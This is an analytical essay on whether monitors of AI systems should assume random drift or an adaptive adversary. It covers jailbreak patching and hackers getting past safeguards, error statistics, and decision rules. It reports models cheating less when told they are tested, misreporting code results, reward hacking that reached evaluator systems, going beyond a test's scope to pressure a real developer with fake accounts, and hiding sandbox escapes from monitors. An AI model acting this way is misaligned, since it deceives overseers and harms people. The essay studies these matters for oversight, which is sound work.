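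Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that Talos found these files because the hackers had exposed them online through their own security mistakes. The sample therefore probably contains too many careless people and too few skilled ones, who may use better methods and leave no logs. It may also contain too few people who gave up after a refusal, since they would have had less to leave behind. Missing those people would make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

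Talos doesn't say what share of harmful requests the models refused, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its analysis. In some cases, it couldn't tell whether a user was a criminal or a security tester with real permission, and helping a real tester isn't a failure. In other cases, the conversation is missing. For example, one operator used tools built with AI help to collect data from 54 systems, but Talos recovered only instructions, code and output, which don't show whether the model ever refused.

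The logs support both sides of the argument about worst-case adversaries. These attackers were far less sophisticated than the experts who spend 30 hours on one jailbreak, so a designer who thinks only about such experts could overlook much simpler failures. But these attackers still got past the safeguards, and they have no reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works. Spammers began disguising their messages once filters blocked the plain ones, and these attackers might well adapt in the same way.

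The logs are also consistent with the good results for Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic tested those filters on questions about weapons of mass destruction, where few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed instructions. In cybersecurity, by contrast, criminals and defenders make many of the same requests, which leaves the models "in a tough spot", as Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios.

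These requests weren't disguised, so a filter that is better at spotting disguises won't solve this problem. In an explanation of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses of work such as penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) differ in who is doing it and with what authorization. The company expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

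### Patching after each attack

If an expert can break most safeguards in a day or so, the developer's response time matters, as it did for card fraud. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find each new jailbreak, and the developer takes 18 days to block it. The attacker then has a working jailbreak on 18 days out of every 19. If the developer blocks it in one day, the attacker has one only half the time.

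This calculation assumes that the developer learns about each jailbreak as soon as the attacker starts using it, and that the next one is no harder to find. An attacker who uses a jailbreak rarely and tells nobody could keep using it for much longer. But each fix may make the next jailbreak harder to find.

Anthropic announced the new classifier on June 30, 18 days after the US imposed export controls on Fable 5. This isn't a good measure of how fast a developer can patch a model that is in use, because Fable 5 was offline and Anthropic had to satisfy the government before restoring it. Because the model was offline, attackers also couldn't look for a way around the patch while Anthropic was working on it. The classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the reported technique, not to new variations of it.

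Anthropic has since made plans to respond faster. It is creating a team to watch around the clock for reports of important jailbreaks, and it has invited outside researchers to submit them. It says it will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says that, according to a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity.

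Developers can't treat every reported jailbreak as an emergency, and each hurried patch may block more harmless requests. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, is meant to help them decide which to fix first. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated 0 regardless of the other three factors.

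Ratings can therefore change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find Log4Shell. Today the jailbreak would rate 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

A patch also needs independent testing. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

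Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer no longer controls those copies and can't patch them. The UK institute also points out that building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so strong safeguards on today's best models won't keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever. It argues that they can still delay when that ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

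## Are an AI system's own failures random or strategic?

A person who writes a jailbreak is trying to get past the safeguard. When an AI system cheats on a task or deletes the wrong files without anyone prompting it to, it is harder to tell why. For the purposes of oversight, the system is an adversary if its failures change in response to the monitor. Whether it does better on a second try or fails the same way every time doesn't settle that question.

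### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is random. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and compared the answers. The part of the error that repeats is bias, and the part that changes from one attempt to the next is variance:

Error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. Statisticians usually measure variance by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed, so the randomness came from the element of chance in how a language model picks its words and, on multiple-choice tests, from changing the worked examples in the prompt.

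Suppose two models each fail 10% of the time on a set of 100 tasks. Model A always fails the same 10 tasks and never fails the others, while model B has a 10% chance of failing each task. A failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. If a model fails a task with probability p, its average squared error on that task is p, which is the sum of its squared bias, p², and its variance, p(1 − p).

| | Model A | Model B |
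|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Share of error due to variance | 0% | 90% |
| Failures after a majority vote of three attempts | 10% | 2.8% |

Model A, which fails on the same tasks every time, and model B, which fails at random, can have the same score on an ordinary test, but they need different precautions. Running each task three times and taking the majority answer removes most of B's failures and none of A's. Hägele and colleagues saw the same effect when they averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, as variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Voting is less useful when an agent's first attempt can't be undone, such as when it sends money.

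### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitudes to topics such as being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers replaced squared error with a measure of how far the model's probabilities were from the right answer. Other versions of the split gave similar results.

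Their most consistent finding was that variance made up more of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer and on software tasks where agents took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, they divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. But when they told models to reason for longer, that share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself may not be the cause.

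The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

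Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the systems to have. If so, a monitor designed for random failures would cover much of the danger.

### What the critics dispute

Some of the criticism was about the word "incoherence". Critics pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same answer has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent. A nearly perfect model could count as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors were mostly random. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model. But he thought a nearly perfect model with random errors would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because its bad behavior would be less likely to serve a single aim across copies and over time.

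Critics also objected that the abstract stressed cases where larger models were more incoherent, although most of the size experiments showed no change or the opposite. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how you weigh the experiments, and that he had concluded only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. He apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. The revised post describes the relationship as inconsistent, which seems right.

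The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, but its cause is disputed. One critic suggested that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer attempts at the same question would vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. Grouping the attempts by length doesn't rule this out.

The largest disagreement is about forecasting. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the errors of far more capable systems better than thought experiments do. That may be true for the errors these experiments mostly measured, which were mistakes on tasks with a known right answer, but deliberate misbehavior could follow a different trend.

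### Can a strategic failure look random?

A wrong answer to a chemistry question usually comes from a lack of skill, so it is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had something to gain by failing. The questions about disconnection are more relevant, and Sonnet 4 answered one of them differently in nearly every sample. But a model's stated attitude may differ from its actions. The open-ended version of these questions also has no right answer, so the researchers could measure how much the answers varied but not how biased they were.

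Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive AI system would show up as bias, since it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want. This is true if the system pursues that outcome during the test. A system that behaves well until testing ends, like the adversary in Singh's certification bound, adds no error to the test.

A strategic system could also act at random, as inspectors do, to be harder to predict. If it sabotaged one task in ten at random, its figures would match model B's, with 90% of the error due to variance. Conversely, a model that always reads 3/4 as March 4 when the user means April 3 is not being strategic, even though its error is entirely bias.

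An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how purposeful behavior can look like variance. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. If each of those runs counts as one error, variance accounts for 34/43 of the error, or 79%.

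Yet the actions within a single run could be highly organized. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Hägele and colleagues' measure compares separate runs, so it can't detect when the steps within one run serve the same aim.

Averages can hide rare failures here too. If a model has a 5% chance of making a random mistake on each of 10,000 tasks, 95% of its error is variance. If it also sabotages one particular task every time, variance's share of the error falls only to 94.8%, and the average error rate rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Neither figure would be useful as a warning, even if that task controls a power station.

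Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. The company thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. But it lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

### Recognizing a test and acting on it

A more direct way to look for strategy is to check whether a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching. A model may recognize that it could be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, but this matters for oversight mainly if the model then changes what it does.

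Models' awareness that they may be under evaluation is clearly common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties monitors rely on are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded it was being tested, or whether it acted differently when it did.

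Anthropic's own measure is more closely tied to behavior. The company used tools that read a model's internal state and had a judge score how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, meaning the readings linked awareness to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

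An experiment can show whether a model's failures are random or strategic by changing only what the model knows about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt in some runs: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 too.

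This is fairly good evidence that information about the test affected Fable 5.2's behavior. But the comparison covers a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls research done in a couple of days very tentative. The extra line might also have been a reminder to behave well. A better control would add a reminder that didn't mention a test.

peralice also found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the tasks built to tempt it, but did exploit weaknesses in an ordinary coding benchmark. In some of the tempting tasks, it had misreported the numbers in its own code, so that cheating at first looked like a grading error. An operator who relied on obvious traps would have overestimated its honesty.

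凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI found agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. This passes the dividing test because the text changes in response to the monitor. The change doesn't show that the agents had anything to hide, but it gives the monitor less to read.

Models don't always behave better when they believe they are being tested. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. This belief seems to have made attacking more acceptable to it. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its stated belief doesn't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues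 advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior because the model wrote that the situation was simulated.

### What the sandbox tests measure

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

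A newer model may escape less often in tests because training worked or because it recognizes tests more often. Suppose an older model escapes in 40% of test scenarios, and a newer one behaves the same way unless it suspects a test, in which case it never escapes. If the newer model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios, it will escape in 40% of the other 10%, or 4% overall. Evaluators who saw only the escape rate couldn't distinguish this model from one that had really improved.

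XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed in October over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Both causes could be at work. According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in its models' safety.

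AISI tested whether models could escape a sandbox unnoticed when told to try. The monitor had access to the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

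These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic reported a lower tendency to escape and AISI measured how well the model could hide an escape. A model can become less inclined to misbehave and also better at hiding it. An operator who is fairly sure that a model is not inclined to misbehave can worry less about how well it could hide misbehavior, but evaluation awareness makes that inclination harder to measure.

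Other tests point to the same growth in skill. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. But the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions, which suggests that long and complicated misbehavior is still hard to hide.

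Apollo Research (2026) also warns of models that behave well only until testing ends. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews, found that experts disagree about whether test scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving provide any meaningful evidence.

### Selection without a plan

Failures can also adapt to a monitor without any intention behind them. If developers penalize a model during training whenever a monitor raises an alarm, training will make the behavior the monitor recognizes less common. Training won't reduce behavior the monitor misses in this way, and may even reinforce that behavior if it earns a high score.

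Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and the monitor can detect 95% of the cheating. Each round of training halves the detectable cheating. The table shows the result after five rounds if the undetectable cheating stays constant, and if it grows by half each round because it earns reward.

| | Recognized cheating | Missed cheating | Monitor's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% of tasks | 0.5% | 95% |
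| After, if missed cheating stays level | 0.3% | 0.5% | 37% |
| After, if missed cheating grows | 0.3% | 3.8% | 7% |

Training reduced cheating in both cases, from 10% of tasks to 0.8% or 4.1%, but an operator who counted alarms would think it had fallen to 0.3%. The monitor hasn't changed, and the model can evade it without a plan. By the dividing test, this is closer to an adversary than to drift, because what the monitor can detect determines which failures survive. The adaptation stops when training ends. A different monitor, not used in training, could then give a fairer estimate of the remaining cheating, as long as it doesn't miss the same failures.

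Choosing between finished models has a similar effect. If a developer trains many candidates and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, that model may have few alarms because it behaves well or because the monitor misses its kind of misbehavior. If these two causes vary independently and by about the same amount across candidates, a released model whose alarm rate is two percentage points below average will typically have a misbehavior rate only about one point below average.

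These are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, choosing the candidate with the best score tends to favor candidates whose scores err upward. In the extremal variant, strong optimization leads to unusual conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. The causal variant occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to indicate, as when training removes talk of cheating from a model's reasoning but not the cheating. Only the adversarial variant requires another agent with its own aims.

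Recent models provide many examples of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. In one cyber test, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI used a monitor to count cheating attempts across its tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. The model in the cyber test was clearly pursuing a score, but that doesn't show it was trying to avoid the monitor.

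Other failures seem closer to intentional. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task for which Fable 5.2 knew the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it. The model reasoned that an honest answer would score worse, and in cases like this it sometimes gives the answer it expects to score better. N8 Programs calls such behavior "sparks of scheming" and argues that the motives often look well-meaning. Good motives don't make the behavior any easier to monitor, because the model is still adjusting its answers to whatever checks them.

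Hägele and colleagues count errors that come from rewarding the wrong thing as bias. They worry that these errors would come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink, and they conclude that research on reward hacking matters relatively more.

### When checkers rely on each other

Oversight could also weaken without any evasion if several agents share the checking and each leaves it to the others. Suppose an agent working alone catches 80% of problems. If a second agent checks just as carefully and its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, the two miss only 4%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 50%, they miss 25%, more than the 20% one agent would miss alone.

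Failures caused by neglect would be neither independent accidents nor attempts at evasion. Clearer responsibilities might fix them, but wouldn't stop an agent trying to get past the checks.

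## When is each assumption warranted?

The choice between designing a monitor for drift and designing it for an adversary depends on how likely an adversary is and how much harm each mistake would do. An adaptive adversary can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it if the operator has built the monitor for drift. Building for an adversary that never turns up subjects users to needless refusals and leaves the operator paying for reviewers who find nothing.

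### An expected-loss rule

Suppose both designs handle accidental failures equally well, so the only uncertainty is whether an adaptive opponent appears in the next year. L1 is the loss the opponent would cause under the drift design, and L2 is the loss it would cause under the adversarial design. C is the extra loss the operator incurs by using the adversarial design, including from false alarms, reduced usefulness and added computing, whether or not an opponent appears.

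If the chance of an opponent is π, the drift design loses πL1 on average and the adversarial design loses C + πL2. The adversarial design is therefore better when

π > C/(L1 − L2)

If C = 2, L1 = 100 and L2 = 20, all in the same unit, the threshold is 2/80, or 2.5%. When the chance of an opponent is 1%, the average loss is 1 with the drift design and 2.2 with the adversarial design. When the chance is 10%, the average loss is 10 with the drift design and 4 with the adversarial design.

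If C falls eightfold, to 0.25, the threshold drops to about 0.3%. Anthropic's jailbreak filters needed an eighth as much computing after the company added a probe to the two-stage version. But C also includes refusals of harmless requests, which didn't fall, so the threshold for a real service would drop by less.

The threshold also depends on how well the protection works. If an opponent could still cause a loss of 95 under the adversarial design, the threshold rises to 2/5, or 40%. It also rises if a blocked attacker can get equally good help from another model, because blocking then prevents little harm. If the losses are a hundred times larger, at 10,000 and 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.025%.

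Assuming that both designs handle accidents equally well somewhat understates the value of the adversarial design. If it also prevents accidental losses worth 1, its net extra cost is 1 and the threshold falls from 2.5% to 1.25%. Strong protection may also deter attackers. If it halves the chance of an attack, the threshold falls only from 2.5% to about 2.2%, because most of the benefit comes from limiting the damage.

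### When nobody knows the probability

Operators often have little idea what π is. They can choose a design without it by using minimax, which picks the one with the smallest worst-case loss. The drift design could lose 100 and the adversarial design 22 (its extra cost of 2 plus the 20), so minimax picks the adversarial design. But it would still do so if C were 79 and the chance of an opponent were one in a million.

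Minimax regret is a less extreme rule. Under this rule, the better choice is the design with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a design's loss and the better design's loss in the same situation. If an opponent turns up, the drift design's regret is 100 − 22, or 78. If none does, the adversarial design's regret is 2. The adversarial design is therefore again the better choice.

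An operator may also be able to give a range, such as 0.5% to 10%. One cautious rule is to compare each design's highest expected loss within the range, which is 10 for the drift design and 4 for the adversarial design, both at 10%. Another is to compare each design's largest expected regret, which is 6 for the drift design (at 10%) and 1.6 for the adversarial design (at 0.5%).

With only two designs to choose from, each of these rules gives the same answer as the expected-loss rule would at some particular probability:

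| Rule | Probability of an opponent it amounts to assuming | Highest C at which it picks the adversarial design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, with an estimate of 1% | 1% | 0.8 |
| Smallest regret over 0.5% to 10% | 5.25% | 4.2 |
| Smallest expected loss at the worst point of that range | 10% | 8 |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 40 |
| Minimax | 100% | 80 |

So an operator who uses minimax to avoid guessing a probability has in effect guessed 100%.

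Adding a bad option can also change which of two better options minimax regret selects. If C is 30, the drift design's largest regret is 50 and the adversarial design's is 30, so the rule selects the adversarial design. A third option is to have no monitor, which saves 25 if there is no opponent and loses 300 if there is one. The rule would not select this option, but including it raises the adversarial design's regret in the case with no opponent to 55. The drift design's largest regret stays at 50, so the rule now selects the drift design.

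A rough range is usually more useful than either rule. If the whole range lies above or below the threshold, the operator doesn't need a better estimate. In the example, the range of 0.5% to 10% includes the threshold of 2.5%, so it would be worth finding out more, for instance by checking how often people already try to get around the monitor.

### The argument for assuming the worst

Some AI safety researchers think operators should assume an adversary even if they can't name one. The best-known statement of this view is *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

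Yudkowsky imagines a program that reads a kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input has about a 1 in 10^2300 chance of causing misbehavior, so even at a billion random inputs a second, the program would almost certainly not misbehave before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program might still find an input that makes it misbehave.

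Yudkowsky thinks the adversary matters less than "the optimization part", meaning that something is selecting for the rare cases that cause trouble. That something could be a training process with no intentions. For example, training against a monitor leaves the failures that the monitor doesn't detect.

"Ordinary paranoia", one of two ways of responding that the dialogue distinguishes, means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer worried about theft of a password file might encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer can still decrypt the file, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. Hiding seven keys wouldn't help much, because whatever let the attacker read the first two would probably reveal the rest.

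It is better still to rely on fewer assumptions. For example, a programmer can store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against what a user types but can't turn back into the password. A thief who reads the password file then won't have the passwords, unless they are easy to guess.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI systems that improve themselves. Developers should make such a system stop after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked the result, so that they don't have to guess how fast it could improve overnight. They should also let it use only methods that an operator has approved, because a list of banned methods protects them only if it includes every dangerous method.

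Assuming a worst-case adversary can also protect against accidents. Yudkowsky's example is OpenBSD, an operating system that has become extremely robust because its developers treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole.

Shlegeris (2021) agrees in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that worst-case thinking is right when something is optimizing against you, but warns that people confuse this reason for pessimism with others. Suppose a misbehaving AI system could get past a monitor in ten ways, and the operator blocks nine. This stops 90% of failures if they happen by chance and equally often in each of the ten ways, but very few if the system looks for a way that works.

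Shlegeris also discusses pessimism as a research method. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a solution to that problem also works in easier situations. A commenter on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* added that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one. These are good reasons for researchers to study adversaries, but they don't show that an operator should adopt the resulting protection, since the cryptographer's solution may add almost no burden in use while a strict AI filter can add a great deal.

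### Is alignment like computer security?

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) argues that alignment research has borrowed too much from computer security. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it.

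Pope accepts that users attack AI systems, but then the adversary is the user. ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations toward breaking its own rules. Pope also thinks good values can't require perfect resistance to attack, because enough pain or exhaustion could make any human behave badly. It matters more whether a person or an AI system tries to avoid such situations.

Machine learning also tolerates changes of a kind that can break a security system. Pope notes that swapping two neighboring layers of a model barely affects its performance, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can create a serious flaw.

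Pope seems right about the training process, and Shlegeris had already made nearly the same point in 2021. Training isn't designed to produce a harmful model, so the concern is how often it produces one by accident. But once a harmful model exists, it may look for gaps in its oversight.

Even if training gives a model good values 99% of the time, a monitor built for an adversary might therefore be justified. If a developer trains one model and runs a million copies, a 1% chance of bad values is a 1% chance that all million are bad, not a guarantee that 10,000 are. The 1% risk is below the 2.5% threshold in the example but above the 0.3% threshold that applies when protection is cheaper.

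Someone also has to measure the 99%, and the figure will be too high if developers measure it with the same monitor they use in training. Pope was writing about the models of early 2023. Since then, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less on one task when told it was part of a benchmark, which is at least weak evidence that models can now respond to oversight.

In a different reply to skeptics such as Pope, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a powerful learner puts pressure on developers' false assumptions even if it isn't anyone's enemy. One of its examples is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults. Some groups ended up with fewer adults because they became less fertile or took longer to mature, but others did so because the insects ate more of the eggs and larvae.

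An AI system that writes code could go wrong in a similar way if its developers penalize the security flaws they find, because training may then reinforce the flaws they can't detect.

A commenter objected that a false assumption can cause harm whether or not the system can discover it, as in a nuclear reactor. A system might also discover the error and do nothing about it. So an operator can't determine whether to expect an adversary from the system's ability to learn alone.

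FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives more practical conditions. According to the paper, an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model, such as a monitor, if training rewards it for doing so or if it is aware of its own situation. It is less likely to do so if its goal has little to do with the helper's output. Developers can partly control this risk by not using a monitor's alarms in training.

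### Where worst-case reasoning stops

For any defense, someone can imagine an attacker who would beat it. After a conference panel described attacks on the power grid and the financial system, Schneier said his own nightmare scenario was "that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios." He criticized this habit in his 2010 CNN essay *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*.

The usual reply is that a threat model provides a stopping point. It might describe an attacker who can send 10,000 messages and see every refusal, but can't read the model's weights or bribe the staff. The operator can stop strengthening the defense once it holds against that attacker.

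This only moves the question to where the threat model should end. The expected-loss rule can help if the operator applies it to one kind of opponent at a time. In this invented example, the operator considers protecting against each opponent in turn:

| Opponent | Chance in a year | Loss the extra protection prevents | Average saving | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
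| Skilled criminal | 5% | 80 | 4 | 2 |
| Foreign intelligence service | 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 20 |

The operator should protect against the skilled criminal and stop there. If an intelligence service could do 100 times as much damage, the average saving would be 50, and the operator should protect against it too. The threat model can therefore show where to stop, but only if someone has at least roughly estimated the chances and losses.

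Those estimates may be wrong, and a guarantee doesn't cover opponents outside the threat model. Yudkowsky's dialogue describes companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control. They assumed that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving bounced messages, some containing bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq.

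The companies could have avoided this by using an address they owned, without asking how likely such an attack was. When removing an assumption has almost no downside, even a very unlikely attack is reason enough to remove it, so there is no need to argue about whether the scenario is far-fetched. But AI operators can't always remove an assumption so easily. For example, a company that wants its model to help biologists can't remove everything the model knows about biology.

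### Conditions that favor each design

An adversary is more likely when somebody gains from a failure. Nobody gains when a camera lens gets dirty, but a fraudster gains when a bank's monitor misses a fraudulent payment. For an AI system, the gain may simply be a higher score in training.

Opponents also need opportunities to attack. Even an unreliable attack will probably succeed eventually if the attacker can keep trying, especially if they can see how the monitor responds. Operators can make retrying harder with identity checks or limits on new accounts. They can also reveal less in their refusals, though this leaves honest users less informed.

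A drift monitor may be good enough even when an adversary is present, if the operator can fix mistakes before they add up. In *Low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behavior over a long period is important. If conditions change, the AI system may do badly for a while, but its developers can retrain it on the new cases before the damage becomes serious.

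Christiano's goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that has the right aims, to at most the order of

ρk√T

Here ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on a given case, and T is the total number of decisions. The maximum total harm is ρT, and the bound is k/√T of that. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, the bound is 1% of the maximum if k is 10 and 10% if k is 100. If k is 1,000, the bound equals the maximum, so it provides no guarantee.

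Slow labels can easily make k that large. If a service makes a million decisions a day and labels take a month, k is 30 million. After ten years √T is only about 60,000, so the bound is useless. Retraining may do much better in practice than the bound guarantees, as it did for card fraud, because few of the decisions made in that month are as bad as possible. Nobody has proved the bound for neural networks either, although Christiano expects something similar to hold.

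The argument fails if one decision can do irreversible damage, or if the AI system can interfere with its own retraining. Christiano also warns that a low-stakes system can still be dangerous if people don't understand what it is doing. Things could get worse through thousands of small changes that no one thought were worth stopping.

| Question | Favors the drift design | Favors the adversarial design |
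|---|---|---|
| Does anyone gain from a failure? | No | Yes, including an AI system that training rewards for it |
| Can they try again? | Each try is slow, expensive or traceable | Tries are cheap and anonymous |
| Do they see how the monitor responds? | Rarely | Every time |
| Can the operator undo the harm? | Usually | No |
| How quickly do labels arrive? | Before much harm can build up | Late, or never |

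The first question matters most, because the next two are about what an opponent could do if there is one. The last two also apply to accidents, so a "no" on reversibility doesn't by itself justify assuming an adversary.

### Three cases

A **hospital triage model** ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need care. Hardly anyone gains from making it fail. A patient might exaggerate symptoms to be seen sooner, but probably visits rarely and never sees the score. A more likely problem is that the hospital starts treating different patients or recording information differently. If the chance of an adaptive opponent is 1 in 1,000 and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, the adversarial design saves 0.08 on average but costs 2.

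A missed heart attack is irreversible, but having a nurse or doctor check the ranking before anyone waits too long protects equally well against accidents and attacks. Labels arrive fairly quickly, since the hospital often learns within days who needed intensive care. They are also somewhat biased, because treatment changes what happens to the patients the model ranked as urgent. The hospital should monitor groups of patients separately so that the average doesn't hide a decline in one group, and use ordinary security measures to protect its computers from hackers.

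When users ask a public chatbot about pathogens, every condition favors assuming an adversary. A few people would gain a great deal from a dangerous answer, and they can open new accounts, reword the question, and see each refusal. Nobody can take the information back once it is released, and a user who gets it won't report the mistake. If protection prevents a loss of a million units and imposes a loss of 2, the threshold for assuming an adversary is a probability of 2 in a million.

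The relevant probability is the chance that someone would use the answer to cause a disaster and couldn't have got the same help elsewhere. This is much lower than the chance that someone asks, but it could still easily be above 2 in a million for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The filter also does more harm than in the example if it blocks most biologists, as Fable 5's did at first. That is a reason to narrow the filter and give verified researchers separate access, but not to rely on spotting trends in the traffic.

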